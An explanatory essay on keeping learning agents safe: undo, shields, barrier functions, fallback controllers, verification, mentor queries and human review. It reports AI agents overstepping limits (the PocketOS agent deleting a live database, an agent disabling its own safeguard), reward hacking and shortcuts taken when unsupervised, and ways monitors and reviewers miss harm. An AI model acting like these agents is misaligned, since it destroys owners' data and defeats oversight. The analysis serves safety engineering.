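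On a plant, the order of events is an imperfect guide to whether a change can be undone. The weather mostly gets warmer between April and July, so a network trained on those months could mistake the effects of warmer weather for permanent damage. Leaving the date and the weather out of its inputs would help, but a running counter or a slowly ageing sensor also reveals the order. It would be worse for the network to treat permanent damage as reversible, which could happen if no compressor failed while the data were being collected, because the network would have no example to teach it that such a failure is permanent.

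Whether a software action can be undone can depend on details that the agent never observes. In mid-April 2026, a Railway customer could undo the deletion of a volume if it was made in the dashboard, but not if it was made through the API. Weeks later, both could be undone. An engineering post by Abdelwahab attributes the difference to the deletion function, which can delete a volume either immediately or after a delay. A model trained on earlier deletions would have had to keep up with the change to the API, whereas a line in the documentation, or better still a technical limit, could resolve the uncertainty immediately.

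### Undo for software agents

Changes to computer systems are easier to undo than changes to cooling plants, because engineers can often save a computer system's state beforehand.

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If an agent has to move a customer's booking from one table to another and fails halfway, the database discards the half-finished change. Once the agent commits the transaction, the result is permanent. A snapshot is a copy of the whole state at one moment, and restoring it removes every later change, good or bad. A compensating action leaves the original action in place and offsets it, as a refund offsets a payment. Selling off unwanted shares is also a compensating action, and it can be very expensive, as it was for Knight Capital.

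STRATUS, which researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM presented in 2025, is a team of language-model agents that repairs cloud services and can undo its own changes. It treats each attempted repair as a transaction. If a repair leaves the service worse, an undo agent reverses the changes and the team tries something else. On two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Being able to undo changes thus helped the agents repair services, much as the requirement to stay able to return helped the simulated Mars rover explore.

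Such a system is meant to ensure that a failed repair never leaves the service worse than before. This works only if every undo restores the earlier state, nothing else changes the system in the meantime, and its health checks detect the harm. The first condition failed at Knight, where removing the new code did not return the servers to harmless behaviour. The second failed at AWS, where two copies of one program were changing the same record. The third would have been hard to meet with the PocketOS agent, because a check of the test environment would not have shown that the live database was gone.

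An undo log also covers only what it records. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer had deleted tables inside a database and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. According to the reply, the two cases were very different because the snapshot used to restore PocketOS's data protects against the deletion of a whole volume. This customer's volume still existed.

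The log may also miss changes to the agent's own memory. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, point out that many agents store facts and past actions for later sessions, and that a corrupted entry can distort what they do next. For example, if an owner restores a database but leaves the agent's note that one of its tables is obsolete, the agent may delete that table again.

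Delayed deletion, Railway's remedy, is simple and would have prevented most of the harm in Crane's case. But a 48-hour delay would be too short for a company that didn't notice a Friday afternoon deletion, like the one at PocketOS, until Monday morning. A longer delay uses more storage and keeps data on a company's disks for longer after people have asked for it to be erased. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect against other harmful changes, such as an agent overwriting every price in a catalogue with zero.

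The owner of DataTalks.Club now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Each night, a program restores the latest one to a new database and runs a query on it to check that recovery works. He has also switched on deletion protection, but notes that a command can switch it off. An agent with permission to run that command could remove the protection and then delete the data, so the backups are safest under an account the agent cannot use.

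Operators cannot use a log or snapshot to recall an e-mail, cancel a completed trade or repair an overheated server. Designers can reduce the risk by putting irreversible steps last. For example, an agent replacing a customer's server can build the new one, copy the data to it and test it before erasing the old one, so that a mistake in the earlier steps only causes a delay.

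## Can automatic limits and fallback controllers replace a supervisor?

Some harm can't be undone, so the best protection stops a harmful action before it takes effect. If no person reviews the agent's actions, the designers have to automate that protection. They can build limits into the training, block unsafe actions, hand control to a simpler controller, or prove before release that the policy stays safe. These methods react far faster than a supervisor, and several come with mathematical guarantees. But each guarantee depends on assumptions about the plant, and the methods protect only against dangers that somebody has specified.

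### A limit on the average

The standard way to train an agent under a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward $r$, each decision has a cost $c$ that measures harm, such as the number of degrees above 27 °C. Over $T$ decisions, the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B,$$

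where $B$ is a budget for the total cost. Many algorithms turn this into a single objective, called the Lagrangian form, by putting a price $\lambda$ on the cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - B\big).$$

The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the agent is over budget and lowers it while the agent is under budget. The designers therefore choose a budget in degrees, and the algorithm finds the penalty during training. With settings A and B from the earlier example, the penalty would settle at 3.75 points per degree, where the two settings score the same.

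Successful training keeps the expected total cost within the budget, but it doesn't make each decision safe, as Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the cooling agent may exceed 27 °C by an average of 0.05 degrees per decision. Over a day's 288 decisions, that allows 14.4 degree-intervals. A single five-minute excursion to 41.4 °C would use the whole day's budget without exceeding it. Because the budget applies to the expected cost, the agent could also run the hall at 37 °C for 72 minutes on one day in ten.

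The agent has an incentive to use its whole budget. If the only settings are A and B, and B saves energy but overheats the hottest rack by 4 degrees, the agent has a trade-off to make. The best policy under this limit chooses B 1.25% of the time, or 18 minutes a day.

Tomashevskiy's remedy is to turn the remaining budget into a limit on each decision. If $R_t$ is the budget left at step $t$, the highest permitted cost is roughly

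$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T-t}\;g_t, \qquad 0 < g_t \le 1.$$

The factor $g_t$ shrinks when conditions are risky or changing quickly. If the proposed action would exceed the limit $\tau_t$, the system substitutes a safer one. Tomashevskiy tested the same trained policy with and without this protection in four simulated driving tasks with changing traffic. With the protection, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. These figures may be unreliable, because the appendix gives mostly identical margins of error for the collision rate, a risk score and the distance to other vehicles, which is implausible for such different quantities.

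The formula can also allow a large excess late in the day. In the cooling example, the limit starts the day at 0.05 degrees. If the agent keeps the temperature below 27 °C all day, the entire budget remains for the last decision, so the limit at 23:55 is 14.4 degrees. A fixed ceiling on every decision would prevent this.

### Blocking an action before it leads to trouble

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to calculate which actions are safe. The designers supply a safety rule and a coarse model of everything the plant might do in response to each action. The calculation then treats control as a game against an opponent who always makes the plant respond in the worst possible way:

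1. Start with all states that do not themselves break the rule.
2. Remove each state in which every available action could lead to a state that breaks the rule or is no longer on the list.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.
4. In each remaining state, allow only actions that lead to another remaining state whatever the opponent does.

The example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The game for this small system has 602 states.

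Suppose the agent proposes to open the valve when the tank holds 94 litres. The tank still has room, so a check of its current level alone would allow this. But the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. The tank could then reach its limit of 100 litres, so the shield keeps the valve closed. At 93 litres, the shield would allow the action because the tank could reach at most 99 litres.

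The blocked action would usually have done no harm, because someone would have been drawing water. Alshiekh and colleagues prove, however, that the shield blocks only what it must. Each blocked action could have led some plant consistent with the model to break the rule, whatever the agent did next. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, during training and afterwards, because it depends only on the actions that reach the plant.

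The shield also depends on the model. If a damaged valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it when the level is at 93 litres could raise the level to 102 litres. The calculation counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so the shield includes no response to one.

For many plants, no action is safe in every case, since a chiller can always fail. Designers then use a probabilistic shield, which allows actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on an agent that had to avoid slipping into lava in a simulated grid. It reports that the agent learned quickly with both thresholds, with a small number of violations. On a plant that runs all day, small risks add up. If each of 288 daily decisions carried an independent risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation a day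 would be 25%.

### Slowing down near the limit

A barrier function suits quantities that change smoothly, such as temperature. The designers choose a function $h(x)$ of the plant's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

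where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The plant may move towards the limit, but it must slow down as it gets closer and stop when it arrives. If it starts in the safe region and always satisfies the inequality, it never leaves.

For the data hall, let $h = 27 - T$, where $T$ is the temperature at the hottest server inlet, and let the warming limit be $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$ per minute. The hall may then warm by up to 0.3 °C per minute at 24 °C, by 0.05 °C per minute at 26.5 °C, and not at all at 27 °C. At each step, a safety filter looks for the setting closest to the agent's proposal that keeps warming within this limit. In Ames and colleagues' version, the controller may sacrifice performance to meet the safety condition, but may not relax the safety condition to improve performance.

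The guarantee assumes continuous control, but the cooling agent acts only every five minutes. With $\alpha(h) = 0.3h$, the hall is allowed to warm by 0.9 °C per minute at 24 °C, and if it continued at that rate it would reach 28.5 °C by the next decision. The guarantee also assumes that some setting always satisfies the inequality. At 26.9 °C the first rule allows only 0.01 °C per minute, and under a heavy load the hall may warm faster than that even with every chiller at full power.

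Unpredicted disturbances weaken the guarantee further. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that the plant then stays only within a larger version of the safe region. The hall might reach 27.4 °C instead of 27 °C, so a careful designer would set the limit lower. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how small fluctuations near the edge can also switch the filter on and off rapidly, which wears out equipment.

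### Handing over while recovery is still possible

A system can hand control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers already trust, instead of correcting single actions. This is called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, and that they must design a new switching rule for each use.

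BCOOLER's old controller took over after a limit had been broken by more than a tolerated amount. That is acceptable if a brief violation does little harm. If the limit must never be broken, the switch has to happen earlier, because the fallback controller needs time to take effect.

Suppose the hall is warming by 0.2 °C per minute and the fallback controller needs ten minutes to stop the rise. The hall will warm by another 2 °C after the switch, so 25 °C is the highest temperature at which the controller can take over and still keep the hall within its 27 °C limit. If the agent keeps control for another five minutes after the hall reaches 24.5 °C, the switch happens at 25.5 °C and the temperature peaks at 27.5 °C. The monitor must therefore hand over at 24.5 °C, while the hall is still well within its limit.

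The general rule is to predict the state that a proposed action would lead to and allow the action only if the fallback controller could recover from that state. The set of recoverable states has to come from a proof or a careful calculation. If the set is too large, the system switches to the fallback controller too late, and if it is too small, the agent rarely runs the plant.

Jäger and colleagues built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated the recoverable states beforehand, which took about 100 minutes for each fallback controller. While driving, the robot selects the part of the result that fits the curve ahead and can choose between two fallback controllers. Its check takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13, so it finishes well within the 50 milliseconds between decisions, which no human supervisor could do.

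The researchers then reversed the main controller's steering to see whether the fallback would rescue the robot. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety calculation, predicting one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. On the real robot it was not nearly enough:

| Steps predicted ahead | Largest deviation on the real robot | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit |
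|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 (0.25 s) | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 (0.5 s) | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 (0.75 s) | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking further ahead compensated for them, but the researchers found the right distance by trial and error, so the proof doesn't cover it. Seventy interventions without a violation are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%. In a more realistic test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot along an urban track. The fallback controller intervened about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

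### Proving a policy safe and repairing it

If a policy is frozen, engineers can try to prove before release that no sequence of its actions leads to an unsafe state. Closed-loop verification starts from a set of possible states and calculates every state the plant could reach under the policy at each later step. If the set of reachable states eventually stops growing and contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe for all time. To keep the calculation manageable, engineers usually let the set include some states that the plant cannot reach, so a safe policy can fail the check.

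*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a program for repairing policies that fail. ReachECO looks for a safe way to continue from the point of failure. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again, because the faulty action may lie many steps before the accident, as when a car approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. Once it finds a safe way, it changes the policy's action only in the situations that need it, and repeats the verification.

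One simulated car controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs but failed verification. ReachECO repaired it in 42 seconds by changing its action in 39 cells, the small regions into which the policy divides all possible states. The fault may have been real but rare, since 1,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, or it may have been an artefact of the enlarged set. Kresse and colleagues leave both possibilities open. In a cruise-control task, all five policies passed verification after repair and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so safety and performance don't always conflict.

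The proof holds only if its model includes everything the real plant can do, and it no longer applies once someone retrains the policy. So far, the method also works only for small systems. One simulated spacecraft-docking policy already involves more than 300 million cells. BCOOLER received 50 measurements, and splitting each into just two ranges would produce about $10^{15}$ cells, although a verifier needs to examine only those the plant can reach.

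### Finding the hazards before writing the limits

All these methods need somebody to define what is unsafe. Safety engineers can do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. They list the circumstances in which a control action would be dangerous if the controller omitted it, took it, took it too early or too late, or kept it up for the wrong length of time. For the cooling agent, the list might include failing to cool when computing load jumps and returning to a warm setting before the racks have recovered.

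Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the procedure to learned policies in *RL-STPA*. Since nobody can inspect a neural network to find out why it produced an action, they divide the agent's mission into phases and test each phase under disturbances. In still air, a simulated delivery drone got past a tree in every test. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

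Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in wind up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. That conclusion is generous, since a 95% success rate means one failure in 20. They acknowledge that their method can miss rare hazards. They planned to retrain the drone with more wind but do not report the results. The idea of a tested operating range is still useful. A data-hall owner could hand control back to the old controller whenever the weather is hotter than anything in the agent's tests.

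### What happens at the edge of the limits

Automatic protection fails most simply when a limit is missing. Some of BCOOLER's 83 constraints had to be revised during its trial. Suppose the cooling agent switches between very cold and very warm air every five minutes but always keeps the inlets below 27 °C. The automatic limits allow every action, but the repeated heating and cooling wears out the servers. An experienced operator might notice the strange pattern even without a rule against it.

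Limits also influence what the agent learns. Supplying warm air usually takes less energy than supplying cold air, so an agent that saves energy under a 27 °C limit tends to settle just below 27 °C. This makes sensor errors more dangerous. If a sensor reads 2 °C too low, a controller with a cautious target of 24 °C actually runs the hall at 26 °C, whereas an agent with a target of 26.9 °C runs it at 28.9 °C. The shield receives the same false reading, so it doesn't intervene.

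A second sensor helps if it fails independently of the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated components remain vulnerable to shared faults and design errors, so designers prefer backups that work differently. A reading can also be out of date by the time the controller uses it. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle delayed observations. Such a shield must choose an action that is safe in every state the plant may have reached since the last reading. If the hall can warm by 1 °C in five minutes and a five-minute-old reading shows 26 °C, the action must also be safe at 27 °C.

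An agent can also come to depend on its protection, as the simulated Walker2D robot did. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, using a simulated pendulum and simulated spacecraft docking. In one docking task, agents trained with a fallback controller succeeded in 92% of tests with it on and 34% with it off. Agents penalised for each intervention depended on it less, succeeding in 73% of tests with it on and 46% with it off. In a three-dimensional version of the task, penalised agents did about equally well with it on (89%) and off (92%). Dependence also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

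Adding the protection only after training causes a different problem. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a policy that had not adapted to its safety filter earned less reward and was slightly less safe. An owner who will always keep the filter on therefore has good reason to train with it, but should also test the policy with the filter off to find out what would happen if it failed.

Wrong models undermine shields, just as they undermined the robot's fallback controller. One response is to plan for a range of possible models. Suppose a pump has failed to start in 2 of 200 attempts. The best estimate of its failure rate is 1%, but the data are compatible with rates from about 0.1% to 3.6%. A shield that tolerates a 2% risk would allow the agent to rely on the pump if it used the best estimate, but not if it used the whole range. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that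 a shield that uses the whole range is safe with high confidence, even while the agent is learning, and becomes less restrictive as data accumulate.

Updating the plant model helps when the plant changes gradually. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that updates the plant model, the shield and the policy together as the agent learns. The method learns from past data, so it can't anticipate the first failure of a new kind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a method that guarantees safety with a learned model if the plant responds smoothly and the model's error estimates are correct. A sudden pump trip violates the first assumption, and the second is hardest to check in unfamiliar conditions, where the owner most needs the guarantee.

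Finally, there may be no safe action left. If two chillers fail on a hot afternoon, no temperature setting can keep the hall below 27 °C. Tomashevskiy's method assumes that a safe alternative always exists. A delivery robot can usually stop safely, but stopping a cooling plant lets the hall overheat. The owner has to decide in advance which harm to accept, such as shutting down less important servers first, and authorise the fallback controller to do it.

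### Why a command line is harder to shield than a chiller

A shield needs a list of possible actions, a model of what each can do, a reliable view of the current state and a written rule. The cooling agent nearly meets these requirements because it sets a single temperature, but a language-model agent on an open computer system cannot easily meet any of them.

The agent acts by writing text, and the 95 characters on an English keyboard allow about $4 \times 10^{39}$ commands of 20 characters, so designers can't check them one by one. Forbidding certain commands doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that may not use the delete command can write a short program that deletes the same files. It can also split a harmful action into steps that each look harmless, such as copying a password in one step and using it in another.

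The effect of a command often depends on the state of other companies' systems, which the shield may not have access to. For example, nothing in the PocketOS agent's command showed that a token meant for web domains could delete the live database. To predict the result, a shield would have needed an up-to-date model of the hosting company's permissions and backups.

Barrier functions and fallback switching rely on a period of warning. A hall at 26 °C is closer to its limit than one at 24 °C, and it takes time to warm up. A database has no comparable measure of how close it is to deletion, and a single command can delete it, so the monitor has to classify each command correctly before it runs. Stopping the agent is usually easier than stopping a cooling plant, but it leaves work unfinished, and a half-completed transfer of customer records may be worse than keeping them all in the old system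 or moving them all to the new one.

Unlike a cooling policy, an agent with administrator rights can also turn off a safeguard or grant itself permissions, as one of OpenAI's agents did during training. Its shield therefore has to run on a separate system that the agent can't change, like the firewall that exposed ROME's mining.

Designers can make the problem more like the chiller by restricting the agent's tools. Instead of a command line, a car rental firm could give its agent three functions: look up a booking, create one, and change its dates. A shield could check every call against a short list of rules, such as one against booking the same car to two customers on the same day. The agent would have no way to delete the database, but it also couldn't repair a faulty server or rewrite the booking software, which is why companies give agents a command line.

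## What does a human supervisor add, and when does supervision fail?

Unlike an automatic limit, a person can reject an action that breaks no written rule if it looks wrong or the agent has misunderstood the job. Cohen and colleagues relied on this ability when they proposed that an agent leave its dangerous experiments to a trusted mentor. Whether the arrangement works depends on how often the agent has to ask and how carefully the person answers.

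### Asking a mentor for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent needs to ask. At each step $t$, their agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The number $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that action $y_t$ causes no catastrophe at that step, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these numbers, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. Over $T$ steps, the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor, called its regret, is

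$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The first product is the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ situations without a catastrophe, and the second is the agent's. A good agent's regret shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. This is a strict standard. For the cooling agent to have a 99% chance of a year without catastrophe, its average risk per decision must be below about one in ten million.

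An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot meet this standard, because it can't tell an untried action that leads to lasting success from one that leads to lasting ruin. A mentor is not always enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as $T$ grows, even if the mentor would never cause one.

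The proof uses a world with many kinds of situation, where knowing the safe action in one kind doesn't help in any other. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions, spread evenly over 10,000 kinds. In each kind, one of two actions carries no risk of catastrophe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

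The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a family of rules simple enough to learn from examples. The agent can then succeed by doing two things:

1. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy, checks with the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the mentor.
2. Before acting, it looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If the nearest one is too different from the present situation, it asks.

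The random checks keep mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the cost of each one.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn a high reward in a world without resets. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently, so if the agent wrecks its plant, all the reward it loses afterwards counts against it. Cohen and colleagues' standard of optimality does not count that loss.

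Over $T$ decisions, the number of requests for help grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a cooling agent that observes one quantity would request help on about 6% of its decisions in the first year. With five quantities it would request help on 38%, and with 50, the number BCOOLER received, on 89%. With 50 quantities, the share over ten years is still 87%. The 2025 paper calls its bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and suggests that an agent could make far fewer requests if it started with existing records.

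Both results depend on an assumption called local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$ is nearly as safe as asking again. The extra risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If the mentor chose 24 °C when it was 20 °C outdoors, that choice is probably still good at 20.5 °C.

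This assumption, like the SafeMDP algorithm, suits temperatures better than computer commands. An agent that asks only in situations it recognises as unfamiliar might not have asked before the PocketOS deletion. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs a perfect measure of distance and a complete view of the situation, and that it is not ready for practical use.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns control to a mentor whenever its own uncertainty makes optimising risky. The paper proves that such an agent eventually does about as well on average as its best mentor, and that its own optimising does not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. If a mentor has once deleted a live database, the guarantee no longer covers that event. The agent reasons with an idealised form of probability, and the paper leaves to future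 work any version that a computer could run.

### People watching an agent learn

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested the mentor's role in Atari games. A person watched an RL agent play a slowed-down game for about four hours and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking while the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

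The researchers chose simple catastrophes for two of the games. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The classifier prevented all of these catastrophes, while agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong classifier also worked on other agents, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the catastrophe.

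In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The reward favoured dying at the right moment, because the agent could then repeat part of that level, where it scores more than on the next one. An early classifier worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found a spot in the top right corner where the classifier did not recognise the danger. The agent waited there for its pursuer, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised rate. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the classifier, which cut deaths to a fiftieth of the unsupervised rate.

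The blocking also had to continue permanently. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes, because further learning sometimes erased what it had learned about the danger. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both its learning and its random choice of actions, which is another reason to freeze a policy.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

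$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempt. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching.

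If an agent running a cooling plant made one decision every five minutes, collecting examples of 120 attempts would take 69 days at the first ratio and 114 years at the second. The experiments also included only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment, which excludes damage such as a compressor wearing out over months.

Later systems still require human labour. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot training, notes that earlier methods generally rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and correct it. In its own method, a second learning agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a person as backup.

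### Does the agent behave when nobody watches?

Supervision can also teach an agent to behave well only when someone is watching. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test for this called the absent supervisor. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, and a shortcut leads over a forbidden tile. In half of the episodes, a supervisor is present and deducts 30 points for stepping on the tile. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there.

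*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the long way earns 41 points whether or not the supervisor is present. The shortcut earns 17 points with the supervisor and 47 without, although its true score is always 17. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the long way when the supervisor is present and the shortcut otherwise. Leike and colleagues trained two RL agents, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. An agent can learn this without intending to deceive, because the reward itself changes with the supervisor's presence.

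One suggested remedy is random inspection. If an inspector checks a fraction $p$ of episodes, the shortcut earns $47-30p$ points on average, so the long way is better once $p$ exceeds 20%. Raising the penalty to 300 points lowers that threshold to 2%. Inspection works only if the inspector can recognise a violation and the agent can't tell which episodes are being checked.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the test without telling them the goal or the rewards. All four preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward and 13.4 on the true score. The models were therefore ignoring the supervisor rather than waiting for it to leave. Højmark and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that supervision can change a model's behaviour,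 because their model acted differently depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

### Why reviewers miss things

Some systems act too fast for people to review each decision. Saunders and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds per judgement in a simple game. At that speed, one person would need 43 hours to review one day's 193,000 speed-limit decisions on the Tennessee highway. At a more realistic 30 seconds each, the review would take about 200 people working eight-hour shifts, and each decision would be out of date by the time someone approved it.

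Even when people have enough time, they get tired of handling each action by hand, as Google's operators did. Others keep approving requests but stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, since most requests are probably harmless.

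According to the software blog Hyrax, human testers in an Anthropic test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic used such results to justify making the classifier the default on several plans. It also had a commercial reason, because users get more work out of an agent that rarely stops to ask. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands each reviewer blocks. Even so, a catch rate of 5% is too low to protect a live database.

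People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, although some users may just have preferred a different approach.

Supervisors can also miss rare faults when they have other work to do. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers performed simulated flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People who only had to watch the gauges did well in both conditions, so the missed failures came from combining supervision with other work, as most plant operators do.

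False alarms make this worse. If a monitor checks every decision the cooling agent makes and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises about 1,050 false alarms a year. If there is one real fault a year, an operator who ignores every alarm is right 99.9% of the time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Even a correct alarm can fail to stop anything, as when OpenAI's on-call staff traced the June alert to its source and let the run continue.

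Finally, people lose skills they don't use. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A plant operator might remember how to start a chiller but not which one to start when two have failed. CISA lists this loss of skill as a risk, along with operators missing safety problems that the AI has missed. Running the plant by hand one day a month would keep the operators in practice but reduce the energy savings.

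### Which actions should a person review?

To see how differently the three main forms of supervision work, suppose a software agent issues 1,000 commands a day, ten of which are irreversible, and a proper review of each command takes two minutes.

| Form of supervision | Delay | Work per day | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every action | At least two minutes per command | 33 hours | Any harm the reviewer recognises in advance |
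| Review of irreversible actions only | At least two minutes for each of ten commands | 20 minutes | Permanent losses, if the system identifies the commands correctly |
| Monitoring with a stop button | None | 24 hours of watching, or less with alarms | Harm that builds up slowly enough to interrupt |

Reviewing every command would take more than four people working full shifts, and each of them would have reviewed more than 50 requests within two hours. After that, if the results of Anthropic's test applied here, they would catch about 5% of dangerous commands. Someone who reviews ten commands a day might stay near the early rate of 17%. That is three times better but still poor, so the reviewer also needs better information. The owner of DataTalks.Club saw the command that destroyed his platform and let it run. He would have been less likely to do so if the request had shown the live database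 and its row count.

The agent should not decide which of its commands are irreversible. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, so it might not have asked for a review. It is safer for the system that carries out the commands to hold irreversible ones until a person approves them, and to treat any command with unknown effects as irreversible. This produces more requests, and if most are harmless, reviewers will start to approve them out of habit. Reviewing only irreversible commands also misses harm from many small reversible steps, such as a series of wrong prices that customers have already paid.

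A stop button works for the cooling agent because it acts in five-minute steps, but it would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Delaying deletions, as Railway does for 48 hours, gives the operator time to press the button without having to approve every deletion.

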